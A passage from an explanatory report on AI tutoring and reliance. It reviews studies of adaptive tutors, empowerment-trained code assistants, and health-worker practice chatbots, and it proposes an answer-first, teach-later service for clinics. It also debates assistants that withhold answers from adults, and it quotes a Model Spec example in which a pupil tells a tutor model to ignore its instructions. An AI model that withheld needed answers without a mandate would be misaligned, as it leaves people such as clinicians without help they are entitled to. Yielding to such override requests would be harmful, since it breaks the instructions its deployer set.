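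These are good reasons not to put much trust in a tutor that has taught only other models. They don't rule out training a tutor with simulated students, as long as its final test is with real people.

Real students have done well with AI tutors that developers built in other ways. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. The average gains from AI and human tutors were equivalent, and one AI tutor matched an expert at about 1/900 of the cost per point gained. But Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found little evidence on whether students could apply what they had learned to new problems or remembered it later.

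### Choosing what to practise and when to help

A tutor also has to decide what the student should try next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Two of the researchers also worked on the Turkish experiment.

All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a serious attempt. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling, then picked the difficulty of the next problem. It used the student's chatbot conversations as well as her code. For example, a student who asked what a line of code meant was probably learning more than one who kept asking for the answer.

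At the end, 770 students took a written exam without AI. Those whose problems the algorithm had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher than the others. This is some of the best evidence for any training method, because it comes from real students, months of use and an unassisted exam. It shows that two groups with the same assistant can learn different amounts depending on what they practise, but it doesn't measure the chatbot's own effect on skill, since every student had one.

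*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) examines when an assistant should give advice at all, which is closer to the problem a clinic faces. Participants chose exercises for fictional people. Sometimes they saw a recommendation with an explanation, sometimes only the explanation, and sometimes they had to ask for help. An algorithm learned which kind of help to give to whom from the choices and test results of 142 people. One version was optimized for correct immediate decisions, and another for correct answers on later questions.

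They then tested both versions in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. The version trained for correct decisions reliably produced them. The version trained for learning led to more learning than the other only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. The researchers suggest that learning is harder to train for because the signal is weaker. Each decision can be scored right away, while learning is measured only by a few questions at the end. Training for learning was also limited because none of the forms of help the algorithm could choose from dependably taught people anything.

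### Helping people reach their own goals

A different approach rewards an assistant for leaving people more able to do whatever they want. Researchers call this empowerment and measure it by how much a person's actions affect what happens next. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests computer code.

They took programs that people had written, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to find how much of the following code was predictable. They then trained the assistant to write only the predictable part and stop, so the programmer doesn't have to write the routine code but still makes the next real decision herself.

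In a test with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a standard one. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted less of the accepted code. A clinic might want a similar assistant that fills in the patient's record but leaves the diagnosis to the clinician.

But the study didn't test what the programmers could do without the assistant. An assistant can empower people by letting them do more with its help, even if they become less able to work without it. An assistant that stops at each decision should at least give people practice at making decisions, which is probably the part of the work most worth keeping.

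### Changing the screen or the task

Some remedies don't change the model. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, 558 British adults practised fractions with an assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request, and another 146 practised without AI. Between problems, some of those with the assistant saw messages that described how they had been using it and suggested something to notice about their own understanding next time.

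With the messages, about 38% of people asked for a full answer at least once, almost the same as without them. But the messages reduced repeat requests. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with the messages and 70% without them.

The messages' benefit on the final test is less certain than their effect on requests, and its confidence interval just includes no effect. People who got only the messages solved 67% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. So the messages may have prevented a loss, but we see no sign that they made people clearly better than ordinary practice would have.

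Maier and colleagues also tried a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no help or only hints, and 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. People used the assistant less, including in ways that might have taught them something, and they did no better on the test. A clinic that rewards staff for avoiding its assistant could get the same result.

Another option is to use AI only for practice, not for the real task. Sehgal and colleagues did this with village health workers in Rajasthan, India, using a chatbot that plays a woman with doubts about contraception. Nobody's health depends on the conversation, so workers can make mistakes freely and trainers can set λ as high as they like.

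The researchers had first tested the workers with a phone call from an actor. When the caller said she needed a son to support her in old age, one worker talked about the risks of another pregnancy. Another worker assured the caller that getting pregnant again while her baby was nine months old would do no harm, but when the researchers interviewed the worker afterward, she explained the risks correctly. A written exam would not have revealed this problem, because she knew the risks but didn't apply that knowledge in conversation.

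Sehgal and colleagues recommend that the chatbot describe what the worker did, such as changing the subject when the caller mentioned her husband, rather than give her a script to repeat. They also warn against grading the worker on whether the caller agrees to contraception, since an informed refusal is a legitimate outcome. The 20 workers each tried the chatbot only once, so nobody knows yet whether practising with it improves their conversations.

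### Developers' rules on reliance

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if she has said she wants to improve.

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with teaching largely through the instructions of developers who build services on the model. In one example, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and take pupils through their homework step by step. The model should keep doing so even when a pupil tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The guidance on reliance that OpenAI added in October 2025 is mainly about emotional reliance and isolation from other people rather than users' skill.

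Under either set of rules, a community health worker who asks for a diagnosis and doesn't say she wants to learn will probably get only the diagnosis. A ministry that wants her to learn from the assistant has to say so in the assistant's instructions.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether models support people's ability to make their own choices, and finds low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. In its test of encouraging learning, a simulated user, usually a student, asks about a topic and requests guidance but not the answer. A model scores well if it gives useful background and lets the user work out the answer. This is a fair test of whether a model respects a learner's wishes, but it can't show whether the model would recognize a learner who asks for the answer, as most people in the American fraction experiment did.

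### Who decides that someone should be learning?

Adults who ask a question usually want an answer, and an assistant that responds with another question can be insulting. A farmer may reasonably prefer spending her evening with her children to learning the chemistry of fertilizer. Rich people hire accountants without having to learn about tax, and it would be odd to demand more self-improvement from people in poor countries just because their help comes from a machine.

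This is a strong argument against training every model to withhold answers. It is weaker in schools, where pupils have always had to do exercises they would prefer to skip, and in jobs where a user's lack of skill could harm someone else. A health worker's patients depend on what she can do during a power cut, so her employer can fairly require her to practise, as airlines do with pilots. But the employer should give her time for it and tell her openly before the assistant starts withholding answers.

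Withholding answers can also fail to build skill. Maier and colleagues cite research in which it discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Other learners take their questions elsewhere. The Taipei platform disabled copying and pasting to prevent this, and in Port Loko Google restricted pupils' accounts to its tutoring mode. Neither measure would stop a nurse who has her own phone. If her clinic's assistant gives only hints, she can use a different one, which may lack local guidelines and store her patients' details on a foreign server.

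The remaining problem is recognizing who is asking. "Fourteen months old, breathing fast, which antibiotic?" could come from a student revising for an exam or from a clinician treating the child, and the message alone doesn't show which. A training college and a clinic can often solve this by giving their users different accounts with different instructions for the model. If there is time, the model can also prompt the user to say. When it remains unclear, giving a clinician only a hint is a much worse mistake than giving a student the full answer, because the child may die, while the student loses one exercise.

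### Answering first and teaching afterwards

The trade-off between an answer and a hint applies when the assistant has only one chance to help. With more chances, a service could give the answer immediately and teach later. If this keeps success now at 95% and raises later unassisted success from 50% to 60% (again an invented figure), it beats giving the answer alone at any λ above zero. The hint beats this combined approach only if λ is above 3, which might be appropriate for a lesson but would be for few clinics.

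A service for community health workers might work like this:

1. A worker describes a child who is breathing fast. The assistant tells her at once what to do, which danger signs to check and whether to send the child to hospital.
2. When the clinic is quiet, it shows her a similar case with a different age and different signs. She writes down her own decision before she sees any comment, as clinical officers do with AI Consult.
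3. The assistant explains what she missed, and a week later it gives her another case.
4. Once she has handled several such cases alone, it starts asking for her plan first when a real patient has the same problem and isn't in danger. If she keeps making the same mistake, it suggests that her supervisor go through it with her.

The second step is adapted from Macina and colleagues' test, in which the student attempts a new problem without the tutor's words. The fourth step includes the gradual withdrawal of help, which their tutor never learned. The practice cases would also give the ministry an ongoing record of what its staff can do unassisted, which almost none of the services in Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda collect.

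Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions, and they got the highest quiz scores in the experiment, but two people are too few to prove much. The main danger is that the teaching never happens. When Penda's clinicians could choose how much explanation they wanted, only 15% of their requests were for the longest kind. A health worker with forty patients waiting will skip the practice cases unless her employer sets aside time for them, and that time has to be taken from other work. The cases also can't teach her to count a child's breaths or hear a wheeze.

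A trial could randomly assign some clinics to get only the assistant's answers and others to get the answers followed by practice cases. Both groups would get the same immediate help, so neither group's patients would receive worse advice. After six months, the researchers could switch the assistant off for a set of test cases and compare the workers' scores. They would also need some clinics without any assistant, because the practice might only make up for skill that workers lost by using the answers.
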